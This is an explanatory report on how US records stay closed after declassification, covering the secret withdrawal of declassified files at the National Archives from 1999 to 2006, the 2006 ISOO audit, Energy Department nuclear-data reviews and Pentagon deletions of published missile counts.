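# Secrecy that outlasts declassification, and how outsiders detect it

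## What declassification removes and what can still keep a record closed

Classification is a formal government decision that disclosing certain information would damage national security, so only people with a security clearance may see it. Declassification formally removes that status, but it does not by itself make a record public. Other laws may still protect the contents, and an archive may take years to prepare the file. Officials sometimes close a declassified record, or close it again after readers have used it, without announcing it. Historians have encountered this problem in the archives of several countries, and a similar one now arises when companies discover dangerous capabilities in their AI models and keep the details to themselves.

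The United States publishes its secrecy rules in unusual detail, so it is a good place to see how a record can be declassified and stay closed. The main text, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), defines declassification as an authorized change of status "from classified information to unclassified information". The definition does not include access. Release is a separate step, in which an agency or archive makes the record available to the public. Even then, a reader has practical access only if they can find the record, order it and read it.

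Order 13526 was still in force in late 2026. Presidents have issued and replaced such orders since Franklin Roosevelt's of 1940, and the Department of Justice notes that the Trump and Biden administrations both retained Obama's. In its August 2026 *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification across the government, described Order 13526 as the source of the current rules. ISOO's list of official notices, which runs to November 4, 2026, includes no successor order.

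### An imaginary memorandum

Suppose that in June 1985 an Air Force planner wrote a ten-page memorandum about basing bombers in an allied country. One paragraph repeated a CIA report from an agent inside the Soviet air defenses. Another summarized the State Department's talks with the host government. A table gave the number of nuclear bombs the base would store, and a technical annex described a radar jammer. The planner stamped the whole memorandum "Secret".

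"Secret" is the middle of three classification levels. It covers information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "serious damage" to national security. The threshold for "Confidential" is damage, and for "Top Secret" it is exceptionally grave damage. Under the present order, an official with classification authority must be able to identify or describe the expected damage. The information must also belong to the government or be under its control, and fall into one of eight subject categories, such as weapons systems or intelligence sources.

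The planner worked under Ronald Reagan's 1982 order, which had abolished automatic declassification (Relyea, 2008, *Security Classified and Controlled Information*). The stamp on the memorandum therefore probably had no end date, only the phrase "Originating Agency's Determination Required". The 2009 order overrides such open-ended markings. If the National Archives judges the memorandum to have permanent historical value, its classification lapses on December 31, 2010, the end of the twenty-fifth year, even if nobody has reviewed it.

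That is the default, and the order lists nine grounds for exemption. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes other routes to declassification, including some in which Congress or the President makes the final decision and others in which any US person can ask the originating agency to review a document.

### Other agencies' equities

The Air Force can declassify only its own pages of the memorandum. The CIA and the State Department each have an equity in it, which is an agency's claim to decide whether to declassify its information in another agency's record. The Air Force reviewer tabs the document and marks it for referral, which means asking each agency to review its part.

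After the National Declassification Center, a unit of the National Archives, refers the memorandum to the CIA, the agency has a year to decide, starting when the Center makes the document available for review. If the agency gives no final answer in that time, its information in the memorandum is automatically declassified. The deadline does not limit the wait before review, because the Center sets the schedule for making the document available.

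Only some agencies can claim an exemption, and ISOO (2026) lists them with the grounds open to each at 25, 50 and 75 years. Seven bodies, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the United States Mint, can keep some information classified past 75 years. The Mint's ground covers emergency plans and the vulnerabilities of installations. The CIA's paragraph about its agent could therefore stay classified beyond 2060. The State Department has narrower powers, and in July 2026 ISOO's *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026) announced new guidance on which historical information reviewers should send there.

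One exempt paragraph can keep a ten-page document closed, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Declassification* rules say that agencies doing automatic declassification are "encouraged but are not required" to redact, that is, to delete the exempt part and release the rest. A reader can request a mandatory declassification review in writing, but the request must describe the document well enough for staff to locate it. In that review, the agency must go through the text line by line and redact unless doing so would distort the meaning. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to an interagency panel.

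### The nuclear table

The executive order does not cover the table of bombs. Congress created a separate system of secrecy in the Atomic Energy Act, and the order expressly exempts information under that system. The Act has two relevant categories.

Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as enriched uranium or plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Formerly Restricted Data is information that officials have removed from that category because it relates mainly to the military use of atomic weapons. The number of bombs at an air base is a typical example. Such information is still classified under the Act, although the name leads many readers to think otherwise.

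Neither kind of nuclear data is declassified automatically, however old it is. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a reviewer who finds the markings, or suspects that a document contains unmarked nuclear data, must refer the document to the Department of Energy. Suspicion alone is enough to hold it back, and Congress applied the same caution to files already declassified when it ordered a re-review for nuclear data in the late 1990s. If the Department of Energy removes the designation, any information still classified under the executive order goes back to the agency concerned for another decision.

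### Restrictions outside the classification system

Even if the CIA, the State Department and the Department of Energy have all finished and every line of the memorandum is unclassified, it can still be withheld. Under the order, an agency that declassifies information after a mandatory review must release it "unless withholding is otherwise authorized and warranted under applicable law." Most of the secrecy that outlasts declassification depends on this broad exception.

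The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. The first protects classified information, so it no longer applies once a record is declassified. The Department of Justice states that this exemption covers only information an agency has properly classified, not information it could have classified. Declassification does not affect the other eight exemptions. The third covers information that other statutes keep secret, and the CIA can use it with the National Security Act to withhold its agent's identity. The sixth protects personal privacy, so a pilot's medical details could stay blacked out while the pilot is alive.

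Two further rules protect the radar annex. Under Defense Department Instruction 5230.24, technical documents carry a distribution statement lettered from A to F. Statement A permits public release, while statement D limits a report to the department and its US contractors. The statement stays on the report after declassification until the office that controls the document changes or removes it. A 1983 law also allows the Secretary of Defense to withhold technical data with a military or space application if sending it abroad would require an export license. Because a public archive is open to foreigners, this export rule also restricts what Americans can read there.

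Unclassified material can also carry a general warning label. In 1971, a House subcommittee asked agencies which such labels they used, and the agencies named 58, including "For Official Use Only". Relyea reports that agencies often cited no authority for the labels, or only a handbook or circular. In 2010, Obama replaced these labels with a single program, Controlled Unclassified Information. It covers unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect or to distribute only within limits. Personal data and the export-controlled annex can both qualify.

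The new program is more orderly than the old labels. In guidance of September 2, 2026, ISOO (2026) told agencies to give all such information a date or event at which control ends, and to set up a process for challenging the label. Agencies must report the outcome of a challenge to "authorized holders" of the information, but the guidance does not require them to tell the public. In principle, the label should not decide a freedom of information request. A State Department official, William Blair, told the House subcommittee in 1972 that such a marking was "not relevant" to whether the public could have a document, and an agency today still needs an exemption to withhold one. A cautious clerk may still treat the marking as a reason to refuse.

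### From the archive to the desk

A memorandum that has passed every legal test may still be in a box that no archivist has opened. Staff must mark it as declassified, remove any pages that remain closed, and describe the file so that a reader can find it. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Air Force told potential suppliers in August 2026 that it had a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

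In *Can We Finally See Those Records?*, David reviewed the automatic declassification program that began in 1995 and found that relatively few high-level records had reached the public, after later orders postponed the deadlines and added exemptions. Such delays are usually public knowledge and often have no motive behind them. But they have the same effect on readers as a refusal, and the two can be hard for outsiders to tell apart.

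The delay also makes a record easier to reclassify, because the Obama administration's order gives less protection to information that has never been properly disclosed to the public. An agency can classify such information even after a reader has asked for it, if it does so document by document and a senior official directs the work. A memorandum that has been declassified but unread for ten years is therefore easier to reclassify than one that a historian has already copied.

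### Declassification "without proper authority"

Suppose the Air Force reviewer misses the paragraph about the agent and never makes the referral, so the memorandum reaches the reading room. A historian cites it, and two years later a CIA officer notices the paragraph.

The CIA could close the paragraph again in two ways. One is reclassification, which means classifying information again after it was properly declassified and released. The other relies on a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions and limitations*, under which information declassified "without proper authority" remains classified. The Air Force had no authority to declassify a CIA secret, so on this view the paragraph was classified the whole time it was on the historian's desk, and the CIA is only restoring its markings.

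| | Reclassification | Restoring markings after declassification "without proper authority" |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The head of the agency, in writing, for each document | Any official with original classification authority over the information |
| What the official must find | Significant and demonstrable damage to national security, and a reasonable prospect of recovering the information without drawing attention to it | That the earlier declassification lacked authority |
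| Open records at the National Archives | The director of ISOO must approve | The official must weigh whether removal would reduce the harm or draw "undue attention"; the director of ISOO decides if the Archivist objects and the information is over 25 years old |

The second route is much easier, and it explains why agencies that pull documents from open shelves deny that they reclassify anything. The denial is accurate under the rule's terms. Agencies also report the two kinds of action to ISOO under separate provisions of the Code of Federal Regulations, so an agency that has withdrawn hundreds of documents can truthfully report no reclassifications.

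The rule is sound because without it, a hurried reviewer in one department could permanently expose another department's agents. Its weakness is that the agency with an interest in secrecy also judges whether the earlier declassification was valid. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2005), the whole provision was two sentences long and required no report to anyone. The reporting duty and the Archivist's right to object were added after historians exposed the withdrawals that agencies made at the National Archives between 1999 and 2006. The Code of Federal Regulations now also requires the Archives to publish quarterly figures on both kinds of action, including the agency responsible, the location, the date, and the number of records and pages. It does not require titles or subjects.

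### Hidden restrictions, deep secrets and shallow ones

A hidden restriction is a limit on access whose existence, authority or extent nobody announces to the people it affects. Authority means who closed the record and under what rule. Extent means how much they closed, whether a line or a whole series of files.

An agency can disclose one of these and conceal another. If the historian requests the memorandum and receives it with the bomb table blacked out and the Atomic Energy Act cited in the margin, nothing about the restriction is hidden. The authority is hidden if the Air Force replies that it has referred the request to another agency but does not name that agency. The order permits this when the connection is itself classified. The quarterly figures show that records were withdrawn and which agency was behind the withdrawals, but not whether a particular memorandum is missing. If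 someone removes the memorandum from its box without leaving a withdrawal notice, the sheet that records a removal, a later visitor has no sign that anything is gone.

The legal scholar David Pozen drew a related distinction in the article *Deep Secrecy* (2010). A secret is shallow if outsiders know that something is being kept from them but not what it is, and deep if they do not know that there is anything to know. The blacked-out table is a shallow secret. Britain's wartime reading of German Enigma messages was a deep one for almost thirty years. Until the 1970s, most historians of the Second World War wrote about its campaigns without suspecting that the codebreaking had happened. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of the secret, who they are, how much they know and how early they learn it.

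When the existence of a record is itself classified, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has the record. The requester then knows that the agency is withholding an answer, but not whether the record exists. Learning even this much requires thinking to ask. Freedom of information requests and mandatory reviews both require the requester to describe what they are looking for, and outsiders don't know enough about a deep secret to do that.

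## The secret withdrawal of declassified records at the US National Archives

In November 2005 Matthew Aid, an independent historian of American intelligence, asked the National Archives for some State Department files. He had photocopied papers from them in the spring of 1996, in the reading room at College Park, Maryland. Staff had since moved all 55 boxes of the files from the open shelves to a storage area for classified records on the sixth floor. In some folders, withdrawal notices had replaced documents that Aid had copies of at home.

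Aid's photocopies proved that reviewers had withdrawn records already open to the public. The withdrawal notices alone couldn't prove this, because archivists leave the same kind of notice whether reviewers held a document back from the start or removed it after the public had read it for years. One of his copies, from a Defense Department file, was of an April 1949 memorandum on the Soviet atomic program by Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of central intelligence. The government declassified the memorandum in 1989 in response to a freedom of information request, Aid copied it in May 1996, and reviewers removed it in July 2005.

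### From a letter to an audit

On December 6, 2005, Aid wrote to Michael Kurtz, the assistant archivist in charge of the records. Aid did not yet know that Kurtz had signed a secret agreement about such withdrawals in 2002. ISOO, the oversight office within the National Archives, began an audit in early January.

On January 27, 2006, Aid sent a memorandum with 15 examples of missing documents and met Archives officials. He brought representatives of several groups that campaign for access to records. The officials told them that agencies had removed about 9,500 documents, or 55,500 pages, since 2001. They also disclosed that a classified memorandum governed the removals, but would not discuss its contents.

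Aid published the 15 examples that February in *Declassification in Reverse*. Eight were already available in the State Department's published history of American foreign policy, in its microfiche supplements, or in the CIA's database of declassified papers. ISOO later found that agencies had withdrawn only 11 of the 15, which was enough to prove the practice but not to show its scale.

The New York Times reported the story on February 21. Allen Weinstein, who had been Archivist of the United States for a year, told a House subcommittee in March that he had first learned of the program from the newspaper, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Government's 'reclassification' concerns House committee* (2006). By then he had imposed a moratorium on further withdrawals. When members asked him about the secret memorandum, he could say only that it was classified.

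One of the groups at the January meeting was the National Security Archive, a private research organization that is not part of the National Archives. Its analyst William Burr had requested the memorandum under the Freedom of Information Act on February 1. According to the National Security Archive's *Secret Agreement Reveals Covert Program to Hide Reclassification from Public* (2006), the government released a heavily redacted version on April 10, which showed an agreement with the Air Force. Three days later Weinstein learned of another agreement, with the CIA, which the CIA declassified the next day. Staff had not thought of that agreement as part of the reclassification program, because it set general procedures rather than covering a particular search (National Archives, 2006). ISOO published its audit on April 26.

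### The agreements with the CIA and the Air Force

The 55 boxes held files from the State Department's intelligence bureau and had been open since 1995. Reviewers had written their decisions by hand on tabs, which were strips of paper wrapped around the documents. A "D" sometimes meant "deny" and sometimes "declassified". An "R" could mean "release" or "refer", and a referred document was supposed to stay closed. As a result, staff released papers that the State Department and the CIA meant to withhold, and withheld papers that both were willing to release.

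Lawyers at the National Archives noticed the errors in 1999 and took the boxes off the shelves. The State Department reviewed the boxes again, and then the CIA did so several times, marking more documents on each pass. By the end, the documents in many boxes were out of their original order, which historians use to work out who read what and when.

The Archives wanted firmer rules in place before this happened again. According to the National Archives' *Background on NARA Classified MOUs* (2006), Archives staff sent the CIA an unclassified draft agreement in early 2001. The CIA revised the draft, classified it and required it to stay classified. The two sides signed the agreement on October 24, 2001.

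The text, now public as the National Archives' *Memorandum of Understanding* (2006), opens with the aim of protecting the CIA's interests without drawing "unnecessary public attention" to the correction. If anyone noticed a possible CIA secret in an open file, the Archives would tell the agency and withhold the records from the public for 30 days. If the CIA needed longer, they would agree on a date, after which the Archives could demand monthly progress reports. If six months passed without a final decision, the Archives would remove only the disputed documents and return the rest to the open files.

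These terms gave readers some protection, but others withheld information from them. CIA reviewers had to write a justification on the tab of each document they wanted closed, but the place marker left in the file gave no reason and did not mention the CIA. Staff could not use the phrase "intelligence document". If a reader asked for the missing paper, the Archives took the request, consulted the CIA and replied on the CIA's behalf. A reader could tell that something was missing, but not who had removed it or under what authority.

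The Air Force agreement of March 2002 followed the same model. It also committed the Archives to concealing why certain reviewers were in the building, even from Archives employees who lacked a "validated need-to-know". The government kept parts of the agreement classified, including the names of some participants. Burr suspected that the search concerned old aerial reconnaissance programs, such as the U-2 spy plane, and that the National Security Agency might have been involved.

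Aid wrote that, from October 2001, staff also disguised boxes awaiting this review by labeling them "Records of Concern", the name of a separate program for unclassified material that terrorists might use.

Some outsiders knew at least part of the secret. A committee of outside historians advises the State Department on publishing its records, and the department posts the committee's minutes online. In December 2001 the committee's chairman, Warren Kimball, objected repeatedly to the reclassification of public material. In June 2003 a CIA representative told the committee that the agency wanted to review documents that other agencies had declassified without consulting it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *CIA Withdraws Some Public Records from National Archives* had reported an earlier warning that the Federation of American Scientists found in the minutes. A recruitment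 notice from February 2002 also showed that the defense contractor Raytheon was assembling at least 20 people to do the Air Force's review.

The National Archives later cited the June 2003 minutes as evidence that it had never meant to hide the re-reviews. The minutes show that an attentive outsider could have known about them, but they would not have helped a visitor at College Park find out whether a particular folder was complete.

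### Why the withdrawal notices had recent dates

Agencies could mark documents faster than the Archives could process them, so after a re-review, staff often left a box in closed storage with the tabs still in place. They took out the tabbed documents, inserted the notices and returned the box to use only when a researcher asked for it. They dated each notice with the day of this work, which could be four or five years after the agency's decision.

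This explains why two of the documents Aid had copied carried a withdrawal date of December 2005, although the CIA had finished with the 55 boxes in 2001. Aid was asking for the files that December, and his request probably caused staff to remove the documents then. Anyone who read the dates literally would have concluded that reviewers were working on those boxes in late 2005.

The backlog also made harmless records unavailable. In April 2006, more than 932 boxes were still waiting to be reshelved, 419 of them from the Air Force's re-review, even though nobody had decided to close most of the papers inside.

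### Unclassified records as camouflage

If reviewers remove only the secret pages from an open file, the gaps show where the secrets were. A historian or foreign intelligence service with copies of the file can identify the missing pages and work out what they have in common. In the 55 boxes, the CIA dealt with this by also withdrawing records it knew were unclassified. The agency admitted this to the auditors, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006).

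Much of the withdrawal appears to have been camouflage. The CIA's initial re-review identified about half of the records that it eventually withdrew. It proposed to classify fewer than 1% of these in full and 68% in part, and to release the remaining 32%. Instead it withheld all of them, along with about as many unclassified records, for a total of 3,147. Only about a third of the withdrawn records therefore contained anything the CIA had initially proposed to classify. It had also considered closing all 55 boxes instead.

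The CIA did not tell the Archives which records were decoys. Staff assumed everything with a tab was classified, and some readers then filed freedom of information requests for documents that contained no secrets. Most of those requests had been pending for up to four years by the time of the audit. Refusing one under the exemption for classified information would have had no legal basis, and ISOO was still checking whether anyone had done so.

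The tactic also makes it harder for outsiders to draw conclusions from a missing document. Many of Aid's examples were trivial, which he took as a sign of incompetent or excessive secrecy. But ten of the 11 confirmed withdrawals came from the 55 boxes, where reviewers had removed some harmless papers on purpose.

### Ten re-reviews and a sample of 1,353

ISOO looked for every re-review since 1995 that had removed open records on classification grounds. It found ten, which had removed at least 25,315 records in total. In about 40% of these records, the reviewing agency claimed information as its own. Reviewers had set aside the other 60% for another agency to examine.

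For this count, the auditors treated each tab as one record, because agencies had variously counted pages, documents and tabs. The Archives first told them that the Air Force had withdrawn 8,868 records, about half the true number. Meredith Fuchs, the National Security Archive's general counsel, said in History News Network's *Audit Report Exposes Abuse of Classification System* (2006) that her group had believed for two months that the total was 9,500. The Archives admitted that it had not systematically kept track.

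The auditors then read a sample of 1,353 records and sorted them into three groups. They called a withdrawal "appropriate" if any part of the record clearly still qualified for classification. They called doubtful cases "questionable", such as those where the agency's guide was vague. A withdrawal was "inappropriate" if nothing in the record qualified, or if the agency had reclassified it without following proper procedure.

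| Re-review | Records withdrawn | Sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, State Department intelligence files (2000–2001) | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Air Force (from 2002) | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| Kennedy Library (2002–2005) | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, internet collection (2005) | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), Eisenhower Library (2002) | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
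| Energy Department referrals (from 1999) | 2,164 | none | – | – | – |
| CIA, various collections (2000–2003) | 780 | none | – | – | – |
| George H. W. Bush Library (2002) | 318 | none | – | – | – |
| All | 25,315 | 1,353 | 64% | 12% | 24% |

The ten re-reviews fill only eight rows because the Kennedy Library ran two, and the CIA's various collections cover at least two more.

FEMA's result differs from the others because the auditors counted all 134 cases as inappropriate, whether or not the contents were sensitive. The agency had properly released the documents in 1994 and reclassified them, in full or in part, in 2002, when the executive order forbade reclassifying properly released documents.

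In 2005 the CIA learned that a researcher's collection of declassified documents had become available online. The agency's "internet collection" is named after these documents. The CIA traced them to their source at College Park, examined about 50,000 pages there and withdrew 254 records. It had apparently released 28 of the withdrawn records itself, in response to freedom of information requests.

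The auditors' finding that 98% of the Kennedy Library's withdrawals were appropriate looks too generous. Staff there feared that their own earlier reviewers had exceeded their powers, so they referred 1,017 records to other agencies, leaving about a fifth of them on the shelves in the meantime. By April 2006 the agencies had decided on 668 of these and found that 475 were unclassified or could be declassified in full. The auditors judged the withdrawals by the guidance available to the staff at the time. Since most of the records the agencies had decided on needed no protection, "appropriate" seems to mean that it was reasonable to ask them.

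### Weighting the results by size

ISOO calculated its headline shares by pooling all the sampled records, but the sample sizes were far out of proportion to the number of records withdrawn in each re-review. The Air Force accounted for 80% of the withdrawals in the five sampled rows but only 30% of the sample. FEMA's 134 documents made up less than 1% of those withdrawals but 10% of the sample. Without FEMA, the pooled share of inappropriate withdrawals would fall from 24% to about 15%.

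Multiplying each row's result by the number of records withdrawn gives a better estimate for the records as a whole. The calculation is this report's own, based on ISOO's figures. The five sampled rows contain 22,053 records.

About 15,671 of the 22,053 withdrawals, or 71%, were appropriate, calculated as (0.50 × 3,147) + (0.74 × 17,702) + (0.98 × 816) + (0.78 × 254) + (0 × 134).

About 2,590 of the 22,053 withdrawals, or 12%, were inappropriate, based on the sum (0.32 × 3,147) + (0.08 × 17,702) + (0 × 816) + (0.13 × 254) + (1 × 134).

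The remaining 17%, about 3,800 records, were questionable. Weighting therefore halves the share of clearly wrong withdrawals and raises the share of questionable ones.

These estimates exclude 3,262 records that the auditors did not sample. The Energy Department had set aside 2,164 of them for other agencies during its search for nuclear data, and it argued that these referrals were not withdrawals. ISOO discovered the CIA's 780 records from various collections too late to sample them. It skipped the Bush Library's 318 because they were less than 25 years old and so faced a lower standard for classification.

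The weighted figures also depend heavily on the Air Force sample, which was not properly random. The auditors had planned to draw records from every third project on a list, but many boxes were in use or hard to find, so they took the next relevant box on the shelf. They later added records from groups that the sample had underrepresented. Even a random sample of 403 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The auditors also judged the records mainly against a draft declassification guide that the Air Force itself supplied.

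The definition of "appropriate" favored the agencies too, because a single classified name was enough to justify withdrawing a whole document. In the internet collection, about 45% of the appropriate withdrawals were based only on a CIA official's name in the list of recipients. Nearly all of these involved one of two names, and the CIA had already declassified one of them elsewhere. Many of the documents were unclassified when written, and someone had later added the official's name by hand in the margin.

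### The agencies' defense

The agencies believed they had been wronged. They had a right to review their own information before anyone released it, and other agencies had released it without asking them. Such mistakes were inevitable because the government had declassified over a billion pages in about ten years, almost four times as many as in the previous 15. The National Archives pointed out that an error rate of only 0.01% would expose tens of thousands of pages. It considered this acceptable for the sake of opening the records, but many agencies did not.

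The evidence supports part of this defense. The auditors agreed that some of the withdrawn information would clearly have put national security at greater risk. The Air Force's judgments were soundest about the intelligence methods that had prompted its search, and weaker about documents it set aside on behalf of the 20 or more other agencies involved. It also planned to review the withdrawn records again and return some of them.

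Some people in government knew about the withdrawals. In June 2000, the CIA told its oversight committees in Congress about the 55 boxes. It also told ISOO, which agreed that the work was not reclassification, because the original release had contained so many errors. The committees had also been told about the Air Force's program, and ISOO received periodic briefings on it. ISOO had intended to audit that program but did not act until January 2006, after Aid's letter, and it acknowledged in the audit that its oversight had been lacking.

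The agencies' defense is weakest in its claim that the earlier releases were improper. They relied on the rule about declassification "without proper authority", but the auditors found that in a number of cases reviewers had simply assumed that authority was lacking. The auditors identified more than 162 likely cases of true reclassification that broke the executive order, including FEMA's 134 documents and the 28 that the CIA had released itself. The order had permitted reclassification since 2003, but no agency had reported a case to ISOO before the audit.

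Reviewers also seldom asked whether a withdrawal would do any good. Some of the removed papers named officials of the 1950s who were probably dead, had apparently never worked under cover, and appeared in other records that the CIA had released. Other removed papers were already in published volumes. Archives staff warned that removing an old document could draw attention to it, but several agencies ignored the warning. At the presidential libraries, where staff resisted more, agencies sometimes dropped their requests.

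Aid suspected that some withdrawals were meant to spare the CIA embarrassment, which the executive order did not accept as a reason for secrecy. His examples included papers on the failure to foresee China's intervention in the Korean War and the 1948 riots in Bogotá. The auditors did not find that this was the motive. They describe reviewers pulling pages for even the most innocuous mention of the CIA, or in many cases just for the word "intelligence".

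### Withdrawals since 2006

The agencies accepted interim rules as soon as the audit came out. These required the Archives to tell the public whenever it withdrew records because of classification, and how many it withdrew. Each notice had to identify the missing record and the reason for its removal as precisely as practicable. The rules applied whether an agency called its action reclassification or said that the original release had lacked authority, because the auditors had found the two hard to tell apart. Weinstein promised that the Archives would never again sign a classified agreement.

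The rules took several years to become permanent. The National Archives' *FY 2009 Report of Withdrawals* still cited the interim version. Today's reports cite the current executive order and the Code of Federal Regulations.

Withdrawals fell immediately after the audit. The National Archives' *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals* listed four records, totaling six pages, for the next five months. There were three the next year. In 2009 the Navy withdrew three documents totaling 172 pages but redacted only eight pages. The largest later cases were 20 records for the CIA in 2014, 19 of which were only redacted, and 18 for the Energy Department on October 1, 2015, the most recent withdrawal on the list. The National Archives' *FY 2025 Report of Records Withdrawn From Public Access*, the latest available, shows none in any quarter up to September 2025.

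That makes 55 records in more than 19 years, compared with at least 25,315 in the seven years before. Better training may explain some of the fall, since most of the mistaken releases dated from the 1990s or earlier, before agencies had learned to recognize one another's secrets. Publicity probably also discouraged some requests.

The reports cover only formal withdrawals for classification reasons. In 2006 the auditors noticed that reviewers had also flagged many documents under laws on privacy, arms exports and other subjects, but did not include these in their total. The reports also omit records that have never reached the shelves. At the time of the audit, about 450 million pages at College Park had been through agency review and were still waiting for archivists to process them. An agency that objects to a document at that stage can keep it closed without the closure appearing in the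 reports.

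## Nuclear data and missile counts deleted from declassified files

In the year to September 2007, the National Archives' new public log listed one withdrawal for the Department of Energy, a seven-page record. Over the same year, the department told Congress it had found 1,821 pages of nuclear secrets in open files and had withdrawn the documents containing them. That figure is the sum of the page counts in three department reports: the *Twenty-Third Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2006), the *Twenty-Fourth Report* (2007) and the *Twenty-Fifth Report* (2007).

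The most likely explanation for the gap is that the log covers only withdrawals under the executive order on classification, as the heading of the National Archives' latest *Report of Records Withdrawn From Public Access* still indicates. The Energy Department was enforcing a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, so a researcher who relied on the log would have missed almost everything the department removed.

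### Secret pages on open shelves

Declassifying a file under a president's order does not declassify any nuclear data in it, because the order cannot override an act of Congress. The table of bombs in the imaginary memorandum would still be classified even if it reached the reading room, where visitors could copy it.

The rules of the 1990s made such mistakes likely. The Clinton administration's 1995 order did not require anyone to read a record before declassifying it. Agencies were supposed to weigh the risks and check files only where necessary, and according to the Information Security Oversight Office, nobody expected "zero defects". Of the 515 documents in the Energy Department's May 2007 report, 307 had improper markings, which may have misled the reviewers. But the department's first report to Congress (Department of Energy, 1999) described whole series of files that agencies had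 opened even though the nuclear documents in them were properly marked.

Congress acted to prevent these errors in October 1998, after allegations of Chinese nuclear espionage, as William Burr recounted in *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (2006). Under the Kyl-Lott amendment, an agency must check a record page by page for nuclear data before declassifying it, unless officials have judged the record "highly unlikely" to contain any. If a reviewer finds nuclear data, the record stays classified until the Secretary of Energy and the agency that holds it agree to release it. These rules are still in force in the U.S. Code, under *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data*.

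The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which campaigns against excessive secrecy, posted the Department of Energy's *Special Historical Records Review Plan* (1999) for carrying out the amendment. FAS predicted that the plan would "dramatically reduce or eliminate" automatic declassification that year. The department also sent reviewers to the National Archives, 15 in January 1999 and 44 by November. They checked both files awaiting release and files already open to the public.

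### Pages surveyed, found and withdrawn

The Department of Energy's first report on inadvertent releases covered those made before the amendment. Its reviewers audited about 948,000 pages and identified documents totaling about 14,890 pages. For the department's *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999), reviewers audited about 52 million pages and found only 25 documents, totaling about 560 pages, of which about 40 were classified.

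Burr used the Department of Energy's figures to give a running total as of August 2006. That total is less than half of the first report's 14,890 pages, so it must leave them out. *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006) gives the figures for the twenty-second report, and the department's next three reports bring the count up to May 2007.

| Period or report | Pages surveyed | Pages with nuclear data | Total length of the withdrawn documents |
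|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 to mid-2006 | 204 million | 6,640 | – |
| August 2006 | 465,000 | 736 | – |
| November 2006 | 719,040 | 38 | – |
| February 2007 | 690,780 | 590 | 15,251 pages |
| May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 9,191 pages |
| All | about 210 million | 9,197 | – |

Reviewers found nuclear data on about one page in 23,000. They probably did not read every page described as "surveyed". The department had claimed 52 million pages by the end of 1999, but in April 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office put the re-review at just over 35 million.

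The department withdrew whole documents because of nuclear data on some of their pages, so readers lost more than those pages. In February 2007 it removed documents totaling 15,251 pages, about 26 times the 590 pages that contained nuclear data.

About two-thirds of the pages in Burr's total held Formerly Restricted Data, and the rest held Restricted Data, such as bomb designs. *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the most common find was the location of an old storage depot. By August 2006 the work had cost nearly $22 million, or about $3,300 for each page found.

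Whether this money was well spent depends mostly on the pages in question. The department argued that early bomb designs are valuable because their simplicity makes them the easiest to copy for a country or terrorist group building its first weapon. A single such page could matter, so a costly search is defensible. Burr accepted this, though he doubted that an adversary would have found the pages among so many millions. The argument doesn't apply to information about a depot that closed decades ago. FAS's *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) criticized the program for treating any release as unacceptable, however outdated or harmless the information. For its May 2006 report, the Department of Energy examined almost 2.6 million pages of microfilm and found nine with nuclear data.

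The department had little evidence of harm from the releases. Its first report cited only one case in which a researcher had clearly obtained and used the released secrets, which concerned the deployment of nuclear weapons in a foreign country in the early 1950s, not bomb design.

### Laird's charts, before and after

The Energy Department's reviewers removed documents from the shelves. Burr found that Pentagon reviewers withheld information less visibly, by deleting the numbers of US strategic missiles from the Cold War papers they released, even though the government had published those numbers at the time.

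For years the United States had 1,000 Minuteman and 54 Titan II missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara and later defense secretaries published such figures in their annual reports, partly because a deterrent works only if the other side knows about it. The government had also long given the numbers to the Soviet Union, according to *Cold War Missiles Target of Blackout*, a newspaper article reprinted by History News Network.

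On March 9, 1971, Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defense secretary, gave the House Armed Services Committee a public statement that included charts of American strategic forces. The Government Printing Office published it. In 1975 the BDM Corporation copied several of the charts into a Top Secret history of air and missile defense and marked them "unclassified". The Army later declassified much of this history, but Pentagon reviewers cut the charts. Anyone who compared the released pages with Laird's printed statement could find the missing numbers.

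Burr found the same pattern in other documents that the government had released twice.

| Document | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara's memorandum to the President, December 1964 | Released in 1999; page 1 includes the number "200" | Released in 2006; "200" deleted from page 1, and bomber and missile numbers from page 7 |
| Laird's charts, March 1971 | Published in 1971 with the numbers | Released in the BDM history; charts deleted |
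| Henry Kissinger's talking points on arms control, October 1974 | Released in 1999 with the numbers | Released in May 2006; all numbers of US strategic weapons deleted |

Matthew Aid's photocopies had shown that whole documents were missing from a folder. Burr's comparison of versions detects deletions even when no document has been removed. The earlier version stays open and the new one is released with passages blanked out, so there is no gap in a box and no withdrawal notice. Burr called this an attempt to reclassify information "without actually impounding documents". A reader with only the 2006 copy of McNamara's memorandum would see a blank and reasonably assume that it hid a secret.

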